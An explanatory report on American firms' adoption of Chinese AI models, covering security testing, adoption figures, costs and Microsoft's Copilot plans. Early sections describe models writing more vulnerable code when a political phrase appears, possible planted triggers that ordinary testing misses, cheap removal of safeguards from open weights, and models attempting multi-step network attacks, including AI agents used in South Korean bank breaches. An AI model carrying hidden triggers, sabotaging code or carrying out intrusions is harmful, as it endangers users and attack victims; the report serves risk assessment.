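American developers usually add safeguards to their models, such as filters that check requests and answers. In the security and misuse tests, CAISI left these on for the American models but added none to the Chinese models, which it ran on its own servers as a self-hosting company would. This is a sensible comparison for a company choosing between an American API and its own copy of GLM-5.2. It does not show that Chinese weights are inherently less secure than American weights, because only the American models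 had these safeguards. CAISI included no US open-weight model in these tests, and a company hosting one would also have to add its own filters.

GLM-5.2's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It trailed the newer GPT-5.5 by more on tests that Z.ai could not have seen. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs between languages, the scores were 42 and 78.

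### Why ordinary testing can miss a hidden behaviour

CrowdStrike found the effect of mentioning Tibet because its researchers guessed that politics might matter. A company testing R1 before buying it would have tried its own tasks, had no reason to mention Tibet, and seen reasonable code. Nobody can test every phrase that might appear in a prompt, so a clean result applies only to the conditions tested.

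Even a tester who guesses the right phrase needs many samples to detect its effect. Suppose a model writes vulnerable code 19 percent of the time normally and 27 percent of the time when the phrase is present. A tester would need about 400 programs with the phrase and 400 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Booz Allen notes that acceptance tests at most large companies run each version of a prompt only once. A single secure answer is weak evidence, because the same model could produce a flawed one on the next run.

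The flaws can also be hard to spot. Booz Allen found that much of the vulnerable code passed ordinary review and automated scanners and failed only under more thorough security testing. Reading a model's reasoning sometimes helps. Kimi K2.5 politely refused on ethical grounds while its reasoning referred to what Chinese law bans. But Qwen3-Coder showed only part of its reasoning, so testers must rely mostly on its answers.

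None of these findings shows that a Chinese developer planted a hidden behaviour in a released model, and neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen claims to have found one. Censorship training could accidentally produce the same code as deliberate sabotage, so examining the code alone will not reveal which caused it. The distinction hardly matters to the shop, since a thief can exploit either. It matters more to a defence ministry, because whoever planted a trigger would know the phrase that sets it off and could use it when they chose. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warned in November 2026 that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

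CrowdStrike advises firms to test a model inside the system where they will use it, with that system's actual prompts, rather than rely on generic benchmarks. Firms can also limit damage by reviewing the code a model writes as carefully as they would a new contractor's and by withholding permissions the model does not need. These precautions are worth taking with American models too.

### Attackers and the South Korean bank breaches

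Misuse risk has grown as open-weight models have improved at hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 continued the trend that month. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company with a competent security team would be a harder target. Moonshot published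 K3's weights four days after the institutes released their findings.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safeguards, because it judged the model very capable of finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such safeguards offer little protection once the weights are public. The House committees put the cost of removing them from Z.ai's newest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cited a September report by an American developer that this model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its own developer had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release.

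The breaches of South Korean banks that came to light on 30 September 2026 are an example of this. By 6 October they had exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at at least seven financial institutions, according to Smalley (2026) in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. Shinhan Bank accounted for about 25,000 of them, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee (2026) in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*. The data exposed at Shinhan included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

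CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX, an open-source security-testing tool from China, with several language models, mainly DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money, and did not link the attack to any known group. Police had confirmed leaks at seven firms by 9 October and had expanded their team from 28 investigators to 43, as Jhoo (2026) reported in *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*.

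The case is good evidence that criminals use Chinese models but weaker evidence that they need them, because the attacker also had American tools and nobody can say how far the attack would have got without DeepSeek. American companies and DeepSeek can both close abusive customers' accounts on their own services, but nobody can withdraw a model that an attacker runs on a private server.

South Korea's restrictions on DeepSeek in February 2025 could not have prevented the bank breaches, and neither could a refusal by every firm in the country to use Chinese AI. Defenders have to find and fix their weaknesses faster, and AI may help. After the breaches, the Korean financial authorities considered relaxing the rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks could use AI in their defence (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

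## How US companies took up Chinese models, and why others held back

American companies adopted Chinese models despite the findings about hijacking and insecure code. Use grew fastest in 2026, after CAISI and CrowdStrike had published their first results, and no federal rule forbade it outside government and defence work. The number of companies using these models is hard to determine because the published figures count tokens, downloads or payments, and each misses a large part of corporate use.

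### Tokens on OpenRouter

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models from different suppliers. In the best-known figure, Chinese models' share of use rose from about 1 percent to nearly 30 percent. Arab News' *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese* (2025) presented this as growth in global use between late 2024 and August 2025.

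Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) calculated the shares in *State of AI* from OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Chinese open-weight models had a weekly share as low as 1.2 percent in late 2024 and came close to 30 percent only "in some weeks". Their average over the year to November 2025 was about 13 percent, compared with 13.7 percent for open-weight models from other countries and about 70 percent for closed models from outside China. The popular version therefore compares a very low week with the highest ones. It also describes a single marketplace, where more than half of usage came from outside the United States.

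Among American companies on OpenRouter, use of Chinese models rose later and further. These companies sent 4.5 percent of their tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025 and more than 30 percent in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46 percent, according to Quartz (2026), which cited CNBC. Later in July, Fortune (2026) put the share at 57 percent for one week of that month. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cited estimates of about 60 percent from Bloomberg and 63 percent for the first week of July from GuruFocus. CNBC had published its peak of 46 percent on 7 July, so either the share rose sharply within days or the outlets counted differently. The worldwide share was at least 53 percent in the week to 22 November, according to figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

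A model's share of tokens is a poor guide to the share of companies using it, because agents call a model many times to finish one task and reread their own work as they go. Agents sent 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens by November 2026, up from 19 percent in December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion over the same period. A start-up that runs coding agents all night may use more tokens than hundreds of firms that each run a support chat.

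Token shares are an even worse guide to spending. Suppose a company gets 60 percent of its output tokens from DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.28 per million and the rest from Claude Opus 4.8 at $25, the prices in Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. DeepSeek's model then accounts for less than 2 percent of the bill for those tokens. OpenRouter's income shows the same effect. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that the company's revenue per token fell by about 60 percent as Chinese models passed half of its traffic.

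Sinolytics notes that OpenRouter's customers also lean towards independent developers, and large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or through their cloud providers do not appear in the data. The token counts also do not show where customers' data went, because OpenRouter passes requests to more than 70 suppliers, and the supplier of a Chinese model may be an American host or the developer itself.

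### Downloads and payments

Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, according to a study the site published in March 2026 (cited in Sataua, 2026, *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models*). This figure does not directly measure use by US companies, because Hugging Face serves the whole world and downloads are free. A student, a firm comparing ten models and a firm about to offer one to millions of customers may each add one download per model. An automated system that fetches a new copy whenever it restarts can add hundreds.

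Payments are a closer measure of what businesses do. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, tracks what its customers spend on AI. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reported that 4.5 percent of the AI-buying firms in Ramp's data paid a model-serving platform in January 2026 and 6.1 percent did in July. These platforms run open-weight models, including Chinese ones, for their customers, but a firm could use a platform only for American models. Anthropic's share of businesses in July was 43.5 percent and OpenAI's was 39.7 percent. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company.

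The furniture shop could use Qwen for every support chat and barely appear in any of these figures. If it ran the model itself, it would add one download on Hugging Face, but no tokens on OpenRouter and no platform payment in Ramp's data. If it bought a support product that an American vendor had built on Qwen, it would not add even the download. Payments to the Chinese developers would not show much of this use either. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had paid none of these developers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

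The figures are still good evidence that use grew, since both the token shares and the payments in Ramp's data rose. Ramp's figure, a single-digit percentage, is the best guide to the share of ordinary firms that knowingly chose and paid for a hosted open-weight model. None of the figures covers firms whose software suppliers chose the model for them.

### The companies known to use them

Most of the detail about individual companies comes from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee, which asked three companies for documents and briefings in 2026.

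Besides the Qwen model behind its support assistant, Airbnb runs a second customised version of Qwen that summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Airbnb has since told CNBC that its AI "primarily runs on U.S.-native models" and that its use of Chinese ones was "limited", according to Sinolytics. Both statements could be accurate if Airbnb uses American models for a great deal besides support.

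Airbnb has also said that its average time to resolve a customer's problem fell from nearly three hours to six seconds after it introduced the assistant. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, repeats the figure to argue for Chinese models. But the figure compares an automated assistant with what came before it, so it does not show that Qwen did better than an American model would have.

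DoorDash, the food-delivery company, uses Chinese models more widely. According to Bot Mutiny, its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had put into use 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Andy Fang, its chief technology officer, said the company gives "lower-level work" in programming to Moonshot's Kimi and gets better quality for less money.

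Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, released Composer 2 in March 2026 and said it could match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. The company disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, a Chinese model, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). Until then, programmers at a company that had decided against Chinese models could have used one through Cursor without knowing it.

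Two suppliers to the legal profession were more open about using Chinese models, as Nolan reported. Harvey, a legal AI company whose investors include OpenAI, had previously customised closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In August 2026 it announced Harvey Tenet, a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Harvey said that Tenet beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest American models at the time, on complex legal tasks. In the same month Thomson Reuters announced Thomson-1, a model descended from Qwen, to do document review that had previously run on Anthropic's Claude. Harvey was describing its own product, but it already had three American suppliers and so had little reason to switch to a worse base model.

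There is less evidence on other users. Lindy, a start-up, switched entirely from Anthropic's tools to DeepSeek's V4 models, according to Sataua, who cites the Financial Times. Arab News reports that Nvidia, the AI search company Perplexity and Stanford University use Qwen in some of their work. It also quotes an American entrepreneur who saves $400,000 a year with Qwen but declined to be named.

Few of these organisations gave up American models. Yasir Atalan, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, told Sataua that a company might use an open model for one task and Claude for another, and cautioned against seeing this as a wholesale migration. Companies now often automate that choice with software that sends hard requests to an expensive model and routine ones to a cheap model. Harvey and Anysphere, by contrast, chose Chinese models because they wanted a strong base that they could train further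 themselves, and few American developers publish one.

### What the saving comes to

Airbnb's summaries make a useful worked example because their number is public. Assuming that each case has 3,000 tokens of input, about the transcript of a 15-minute call, and 300 tokens of summary, 250,000 summaries a day require 750 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens. The daily cost is 750 times the price per million input tokens plus 75 times the price per million output tokens.

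According to Forkast, DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Those are DeepSeek's own prices, and Western hosts set theirs separately, so the table also includes a host that charges double, which is another assumption. GPT-5.5 represents a leading American model at its June 2026 price. Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model that summer, cost about $10 for input and $50 for output. The cheap American model is OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at its August 2025 launch price of $0.25 for input and $2 for output.

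| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, developer's own service | $0.14 / $0.28 | $126 | $46,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Western host at double the price | $0.28 / $0.56 | $252 | $92,000 |
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 / $2 | $338 | $123,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | $6,000 | $2.2 million |
| Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $11,250 | $4.1 million |

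A company that moved this work from GPT-5.5 to the Western-hosted DeepSeek model would save about $2.1 million a year. About 98 percent of that saving comes from replacing a top model with a small one, so moving to GPT-5 mini would save nearly as much. Choosing DeepSeek over GPT-5 mini would save about $31,000 more a year, which the cost of a legal review could cancel out.

The result depends partly on how much the models reason before they answer, because suppliers bill reasoning as output. If each model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning per summary, the Western-hosted DeepSeek model would be about $163,000 a year cheaper than GPT-5 mini. The comparison also leaves out that GPT-5 mini is the older model and might write worse summaries, and that a company cannot download it and adapt it on its own machines, as Airbnb did with Qwen.

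DoorDash's threshold of $5,000 would pay for about ten million of these summaries at DeepSeek's own prices. Because prices are so low, measures of spending understate how much work Chinese models do, and token counts overstate how much money they earn.

For programming and other agent work, companies less often choose between two small models, because the tasks need more tokens and a more capable model. Prices for more capable models differ widely. Fortune listed output prices of $4.40 per million tokens for GLM-5.2 and $15 for Kimi K3, compared with $50 for Fable. But businesses buy little of the most expensive models. In Ramp's data, Fable 5 accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, and Kharazian concluded that firms will not pay a premium for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. For many firms, a cheaper American model is good enough.

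### Why other companies held back

Some companies avoid Chinese models for ordinary commercial reasons. Jon Gordner, who runs the coding start-up Comment.io, said his company stays with Anthropic and OpenAI because accuracy and speed of development matter more to it than short-term savings, according to eWeek's *Why More Businesses Are Choosing Cheaper Chinese AI Models* (2026). The same reasoning would apply to a cheap American model. Self-hosting also takes money and staff. Atalan put the equipment for running a model locally at around $30,000, and the largest Chinese models would need far more.

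The evidence that firms avoid Chinese models for political reasons comes mostly from individual executives and lawmakers' letters, so it explains why some firms hesitate but doesn't show how many do. Mark Barton, chief technology officer of OMNIUX, told AFP in December 2025 that he was considering Qwen but that some of his clients could be uncomfortable with Chinese-made AI, even for specific tasks. Losing one client may cost such a supplier more than it would save on tokens in a year.

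Barton also feared that the US government might later sanction Alibaba or effectively blacklist its models. "We don't want to get caught in that trap", he said. His worry was reasonable, because the government came close to adding DeepSeek to the Entity List before holding off, and companies could not know which developer might be next or whether a future rule would cover the use of weights as well as exports. Informal pressure was likely even without a ban. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told CNBC he expected both Congress and the executive branch to make clear they did not want American companies to adopt these models, according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* (2026).

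Companies that adopt Chinese models may have to account for the decision. On 31 July 2026 the House committees wrote to DoorDash asking for seven categories of records, according to ComplexDiscovery. One was a list of Chinese models, with the developer, version, modifications and deployment of each. The committees also wanted DoorDash's security and reliability tests and its internal benchmark results, including the method and a comparison of Kimi with American and other non-Chinese models. DoorDash had two weeks to produce the records and another week to prepare a briefing. It has a large engineering department and had run its own tests, but a firm of thirty people that chose Qwen from a list of models for its low price would have had few records to send.

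Politicians made this request, but a large customer's auditor could reasonably ask the same questions, and a firm that buys a derivative model may not know the answers. DoorDash replied that it looked forward to discussing how it uses AI safely and responsibly, according to Quartz (2026). The two chairmen conceded in their letter that lower costs, competitive capabilities and greater customisation were practical reasons to choose Chinese models.

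Firms with public-sector customers face more definite limits. The 2025 defence act already keeps DeepSeek's models out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, and the House committees want to bar all Chinese-developed models from federal contract work, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. A software company with both private and federal clients could run two versions of its product, each with its own model, but it would have to test both and prove to the government which one handled federal work. Using a single American model for everyone is simpler, and for many such firms the money saved by using a Chinese model for private clients would not cover the cost of the second version.

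Reputation matters to firms that sell to consumers. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report from November, describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The plan would work only if companies expected customers to object. Reuters' three sources did not make clear whether it was gaining support.

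Some companies evidently do expect using Chinese models to harm their reputation. Sataua noted that few have disclosed using them, and Sinolytics observed that companies seem to distinguish between using Chinese technology and being seen to use it. This makes reluctance hard to measure, because outsiders cannot tell a company that refuses Chinese models from one that uses them quietly. But Harvey and Thomson Reuters, whose customers are lawyers and tend to be careful with confidential documents, announced their models in August 2026, four months into the House inquiry. Concern about reputation evidently does not deter every firm, at least when the finished product carries an American name.

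### What Western hosting leaves unsolved

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, disagreed with the cautious firms. He saw no "salient issues" of data security, because companies can use the models and build on them without any connection to China. He is largely right about data if the firm uses a Western host or its own machines. Many American start-ups pay hosting companies to keep user data in the United States, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. The House committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China.

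Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Fortune that start-ups adopting cheap Chinese models risk exposing their code and their users' data to foreign surveillance, and that they overlook weaknesses in the models' integrity and reasoning. These risks are easily confused, but mainly the second applies to a firm that uses an American host.

Hosting a Chinese model on American servers does not help much with the other reasons for avoiding it either. Barton's clients were uneasy about a Chinese-made model, and hosting does not change who made it. The defence act bans AI that DeepSeek developed, wherever it runs. An auditor will still ask about the model's origin, and a website notice would still name Qwen.

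The more deeply a company has built a Chinese model into its product, the more weight it should give to the risk of a ban. DoorDash estimated that replacing a model would take almost no time for most uses but six months for one embedded model. A company that uses a standard Chinese model through a host can therefore try it at little risk, as long as it keeps an American model tested and ready. Harvey and Anysphere have more to lose because they trained their own products on top of Kimi. They would have to repeat that work on another base model, and they would have fewer to choose from. According to Chen, Hugging Face found that the largest American open model had under 130 billion parameters in five of the seven months it examined in 2026, while the largest Chinese one never had fewer than 754 billion.

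The furniture shop, by contrast, has almost nothing to gain from using a Chinese model. With 1,000 support chats a day, each with 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, it would pay about $1.12 a day for DeepSeek V4 Flash from the Western host in the table and $1.75 for GPT-5 mini. The Chinese model would save it about $230 a year, which could be less than the cost of answering one letter from a customer worried about China.

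## Microsoft's reported plans to put Chinese models in Copilot

Airbnb and DoorDash chose Chinese models for their own operations. In mid-2026 Microsoft considered putting one in Copilot, the AI assistant it sells to other companies alongside Word, Excel and Outlook. Companies that had never thought about Chinese AI could then have started using it through an existing supplier. Microsoft fine-tuned a DeepSeek model, but named no Chinese model in the line-up it described in November 2026.

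The product was Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks across a user's email, calendar and files, such as finding every overdue invoice and drafting a reminder to each customer. Microsoft built it with the technology behind Anthropic's Claude Cowork and tested it with selected customers from March 2026.

### June: DeepSeek V4 as a cheaper option

Microsoft put Cowork on general sale on 16 June 2026 and began charging for it by use. Customers already needed a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, which costs $30 per user per month (Foley, *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing*, 2026). They now also pay for each task in one-cent credits. The number of credits depends on the model's work, the company data it retrieves, its calls to other software and its running time (Microsoft, *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, 2026).

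Axios reported the DeepSeek plan the same day in *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork*. Microsoft told the outlet that it might offer its own fine-tuned version of DeepSeek V4, or a different open model, to make Cowork cheaper to run than with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Customers would be free not to use it, and Microsoft would run it on Azure, its own cloud. Microsoft said it had already fine-tuned the DeepSeek model and added safeguards, including changes meant to reduce bias. It had not committed to DeepSeek, but expected to offer a lower-cost model within weeks and to confirm its choice then.

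Microsoft's launch post promised Cowork 1, "a secure, fine-tuned model" that would do everyday tasks at a substantially lower cost and without "model bias". The post did not mention DeepSeek or name the model Cowork 1 was based on, but its description closely matches what Microsoft told Axios, so DeepSeek V4 was probably a candidate. Foley described Cowork 1 as a Microsoft-developed model, which could be a fair description of a heavily retrained DeepSeek V4 but would give customers no reason to ask about China.

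Other outlets repeated the Axios report, some in stronger terms. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft DeepSeek*, called a Chinese model the frontrunner, which Microsoft had not said. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork moves to usage-based billing and may tap DeepSeek* linked the plan to a blog post that week by Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, who argued that companies should be able to choose and tune models to suit their own uses and costs.

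TestingCatalog's *Microsoft evaluates different open models for Cowork* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft was testing a broader set of open models for Cowork and had put none of them into production. It also reported that Microsoft was building Cowork so that it could swap the model without changing the software around it.

### Why an agent's running costs matter so much

Unlike a chatbot, an agent calls its model at every step of a task, and each time the model processes the instructions, files and earlier results again.

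Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, emails and files, and needs 40 steps. At each step the model rereads the whole conversation and writes 500 tokens, and the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens. In total it reads about 2.4 million tokens and writes 20,000. At GPT-5.5's June price of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the task costs about $12.40, mostly for rereading. A single answer from the same starting material costs about 12 cents. At DeepSeek's own price for V4 Pro, the 40-step task costs about $1.04.

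Suppliers usually discount text that a model has just read, so real bills are lower. But at full price, a user who delegates 100 such tasks a week would cost $1,240 a week, and even a tenth of that is four times the monthly licence fee. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, told Axios that some users ran hundreds of tasks a week and that "the costs can go very high". Microsoft's tests had shown that it could not offer Cowork for unlimited use.

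DeepSeek would have saved Microsoft less than some headlines implied. Gizchina's *Microsoft Eyes DeepSeek V4 as Copilot Cowork Costs Spike* compared about $50 per million tokens for Anthropic's latest flagship with $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 57-fold difference. Cowork ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which cost $25 per million output tokens, so the difference was closer to 29-fold. The $0.87 is also the price on DeepSeek's own service, and Microsoft would have had to pay to run the model on Azure. A cheaper model also reduces only one of the four parts of a Cowork bill.

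Better software can lower costs without a new model. In Microsoft's internal tests, which used 125 runs of 12 prompts, Copilot Cowork cost an average of 30 to 40 percent less per prompt than Claude Cowork, although both used Opus 4.8.

### July: Kimi K3 and the $600 million

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week The Information, an American technology publication, reported that Microsoft was considering it for Copilot. According to *Microsoft evaluates Kimi K3 for Copilot to lower inference costs* (Chang, 2026), Microsoft had already started adding K3 to Azure while its engineers assessed whether the model could handle some Copilot functions. TechNode's *Microsoft reportedly evaluates Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for Copilot* (2026) reported that Microsoft might move some requests from OpenAI and Anthropic models to K3 but had made no final decision. Both articles credit The Information,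 so they don't independently confirm its report. TechNode quotes nobody at Microsoft, which makes the July story weaker than the June one.

The savings figure has the same origin. TechNode wrote that Microsoft estimated it could save up to $600 million a year in cloud infrastructure costs by moving part of Copilot's work to K3, and linked to a newsletter from The Information. The public evidence for the figure is therefore one publication's account of an internal estimate. TechNode does not explain how much work would move or which models K3 would replace.

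The AI Wire's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that K3 was available on Microsoft Foundry, Azure's model catalogue, by 28 July at $3.30 per million input tokens and $16.50 per million output tokens. For a task with ten input tokens to every output token, that is 38 percent cheaper than GPT-5.5. At list prices, Microsoft would have to move about $1.6 billion a year of GPT-5.5 work to K3 to save the estimated $600 million. Its actual costs for running models are private and probably lower, in which case it would have to move even more. That would be a large migration, but TechNode suggested that any deployment might start with less sensitive workloads.

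Moonshot did not publish K3's weights until 27 July, several days after these reports, so Microsoft's engineers must have tested it through Moonshot's own service or received the weights early. If they used the service, their test prompts would have gone to Moonshot.

### What Copilot customers received

Microsoft did not release Cowork 1 within the few weeks it had promised. *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026), Microsoft's public log of changes to Cowork, still listed the model as "coming soon" when it was last updated on 24 August, ten weeks after the launch. The log had no entry for a release and named no base model. In the meantime, Microsoft had added OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

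At its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft announced that it had just added GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 to Cowork (Microsoft, *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026*, 2026). It also described its own model, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, which decides how much reasoning each step needs. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, wrote that employees could manually select models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither list included Cowork 1, DeepSeek or Kimi.

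The table sets out who stood behind each report and what had come of it in Microsoft's announcements by then.

| Report | Who stood behind it | Outcome by 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork charges by use | Microsoft, publicly | In force since 16 June |
| DeepSeek V4, or another open model, as a cheaper option | Microsoft, through Axios; repeated by The Next Web, The Decoder and others | No release announced |
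| Cowork 1, a low-cost fine-tuned model | Microsoft, publicly, without naming the base | "Coming soon" in August; not in the November line-up |
| Other open models on test for Cowork | Unnamed sources, through TestingCatalog | No release announced |
| Kimi K3 on test for Copilot, saving up to $600 million | The Information; repeated by Chang and TechNode | No decision announced |
| Kimi K3 on Azure | The Information, then The AI Wire | On sale from late July |

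These announcements do not rule out a Chinese model in Copilot. Most users leave Cowork on Auto, a setting that chooses the model for them, and the models Auto can use may differ from those an employee can select by hand. But there is no evidence that Auto sends work to a Chinese model, and Microsoft would take a considerable risk by doing so quietly after discussing the idea in public.

Microsoft may have dropped the DeepSeek plan because of political pressure, which grew over the summer as Congress questioned Airbnb and DoorDash and the federal government put more pressure on vendors. Another possible reason is that Microsoft had cheap models of its own. By July its in-house MAI models were handling tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook, according to The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*, which cited Bloomberg. That was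 a small share of the total, but Microsoft wanted to keep reducing what it spent on other companies' models. The fine-tuned DeepSeek model may also not have been good enough. The public evidence does not favour any one of these explanations.

### Chinese models in cloud catalogues

Microsoft had sold Chinese models through Azure since adding R1 in January 2025. Its Foundry catalogue lets software developers choose a model by name and build their own products on it. Amazon and Google run similar catalogues, Bedrock and Vertex AI, and both added DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, so the American cloud companies had largely accepted hosting Chinese models. The plan Microsoft considered in June went further, because office workers can use Copilot without choosing a model and may not know which one they are using, unlike developers who pick Kimi K3 from a catalogue.

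Specialist hosts supply some of the models in these catalogues. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open models for others, joined Foundry in a public preview in March 2026, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026). K3 reached Foundry through Fireworks in July. Its output price there was 10 percent above the $15 listed for K3 elsewhere that month, so an Azure customer paid little extra to stay with a familiar supplier.

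In August, Moonshot was reportedly negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over terms for hosting and selling K3, and wanted as much as 30 percent of the revenue, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Moonshot and NVIDIA Talks Show Chinese AI Models Moving Into the Enterprise*. The article did not report a signed agreement. Cloud companies can download the weights, so it is not obvious why they would pay for them. One possible reason is that some newer Chinese licences require large users to negotiate. Moonshot's help with running a model of 2.8 trillion parameters could also be worth paying for.

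If the talks succeeded, they would change the political case against Chinese models hosted in the West. Airbnb and DoorDash told Congress that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so American use of free weights did not directly fund those developers. Under a 30 percent revenue share, up to $300 of every $1,000 that customers spent on K3 through Azure would go to Moonshot. Microsoft would also save less on Copilot if the terms covered its own products.

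The headline of the same article also reports talks between Moonshot and Nvidia. Nvidia mainly sells chips to the companies that run models, so a deal with it would probably differ from one with a cloud company that bills customers per token. Nvidia also has less reason than Microsoft to care which model its customers choose, since a popular open model that needs a lot of computing power helps sell chips.

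Vaughan-Nichols argued that the big cloud providers could remove a major barrier to adoption, because they already handle the billing, compliance and infrastructure that companies expect before they deploy a model. Few firms can run a model of K3's size themselves.

### What changes when the supplier is Microsoft

Suppose the furniture shop's bookkeeper uses Cowork to chase unpaid invoices. The shop has a contract with Microsoft and can call Microsoft when something breaks, whereas it would have had to choose, test and maintain a Chinese model it downloaded itself. In its documentation, Microsoft promises that its existing contractual and data-protection commitments cover any other models it hosts for Copilot, and that no data leaves Microsoft. That is stronger protection than a firm of thirty people could usually negotiate.

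The contract gives less protection against bad work. Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork advises users to treat the documents and messages Cowork produces as drafts. It also rules out uses that need guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as legal filings. If Cowork sent a rude payment demand to a customer who had already paid, the shop would have to apologise. Microsoft gives customers more of the responsibility when they build their own assistant on a model from Foundry than when they use a finished service such as Copilot.

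A large vendor can also make a model's origin harder to see. Microsoft distinguishes between AI that it operates and AI that outside companies operate. Outside companies that handle customer data on its behalf are its subprocessors, and Microsoft requires them by contract to meet its security and privacy standards. Anthropic is a subprocessor for Cowork, and Microsoft names it in the application card. If Microsoft ran a model based on DeepSeek V4 on its own servers, DeepSeek would handle no customer data and so would probably not be a subprocessor. An officer checking the list of subprocessors for Chinese companies would find none, even though Microsoft was using a model based on a Chinese one.

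Cowork labels each response with the model that produced it, but the label would read "Cowork 1", so users would learn that the model is based on DeepSeek only if Microsoft disclosed it elsewhere. The application card would be a natural place, since Microsoft already uses it to name the supplier of Cowork's models.

Default settings matter more than labels because many customers never change them. Cowork was off at launch until an administrator switched it on. Microsoft took a different approach that summer to models that OpenAI runs on its own systems. These became available on 9 July and were initially off. Microsoft then planned to switch them on automatically on 24 July for every customer whose administrators had not opted out, according to its *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026). Administrators who missed the notice would have accepted a new data processor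 by default.

The switch for outside providers would not have helped a customer avoid a Chinese model that Microsoft hosts. Topedia's *OpenAI as a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio* explains that the switch does not affect even the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs on Azure. Administrators would have had to know which model to turn off and use a separate setting for individual models. They can also limit spending per user or per group, but a cheap model is the least likely to reach the limit.

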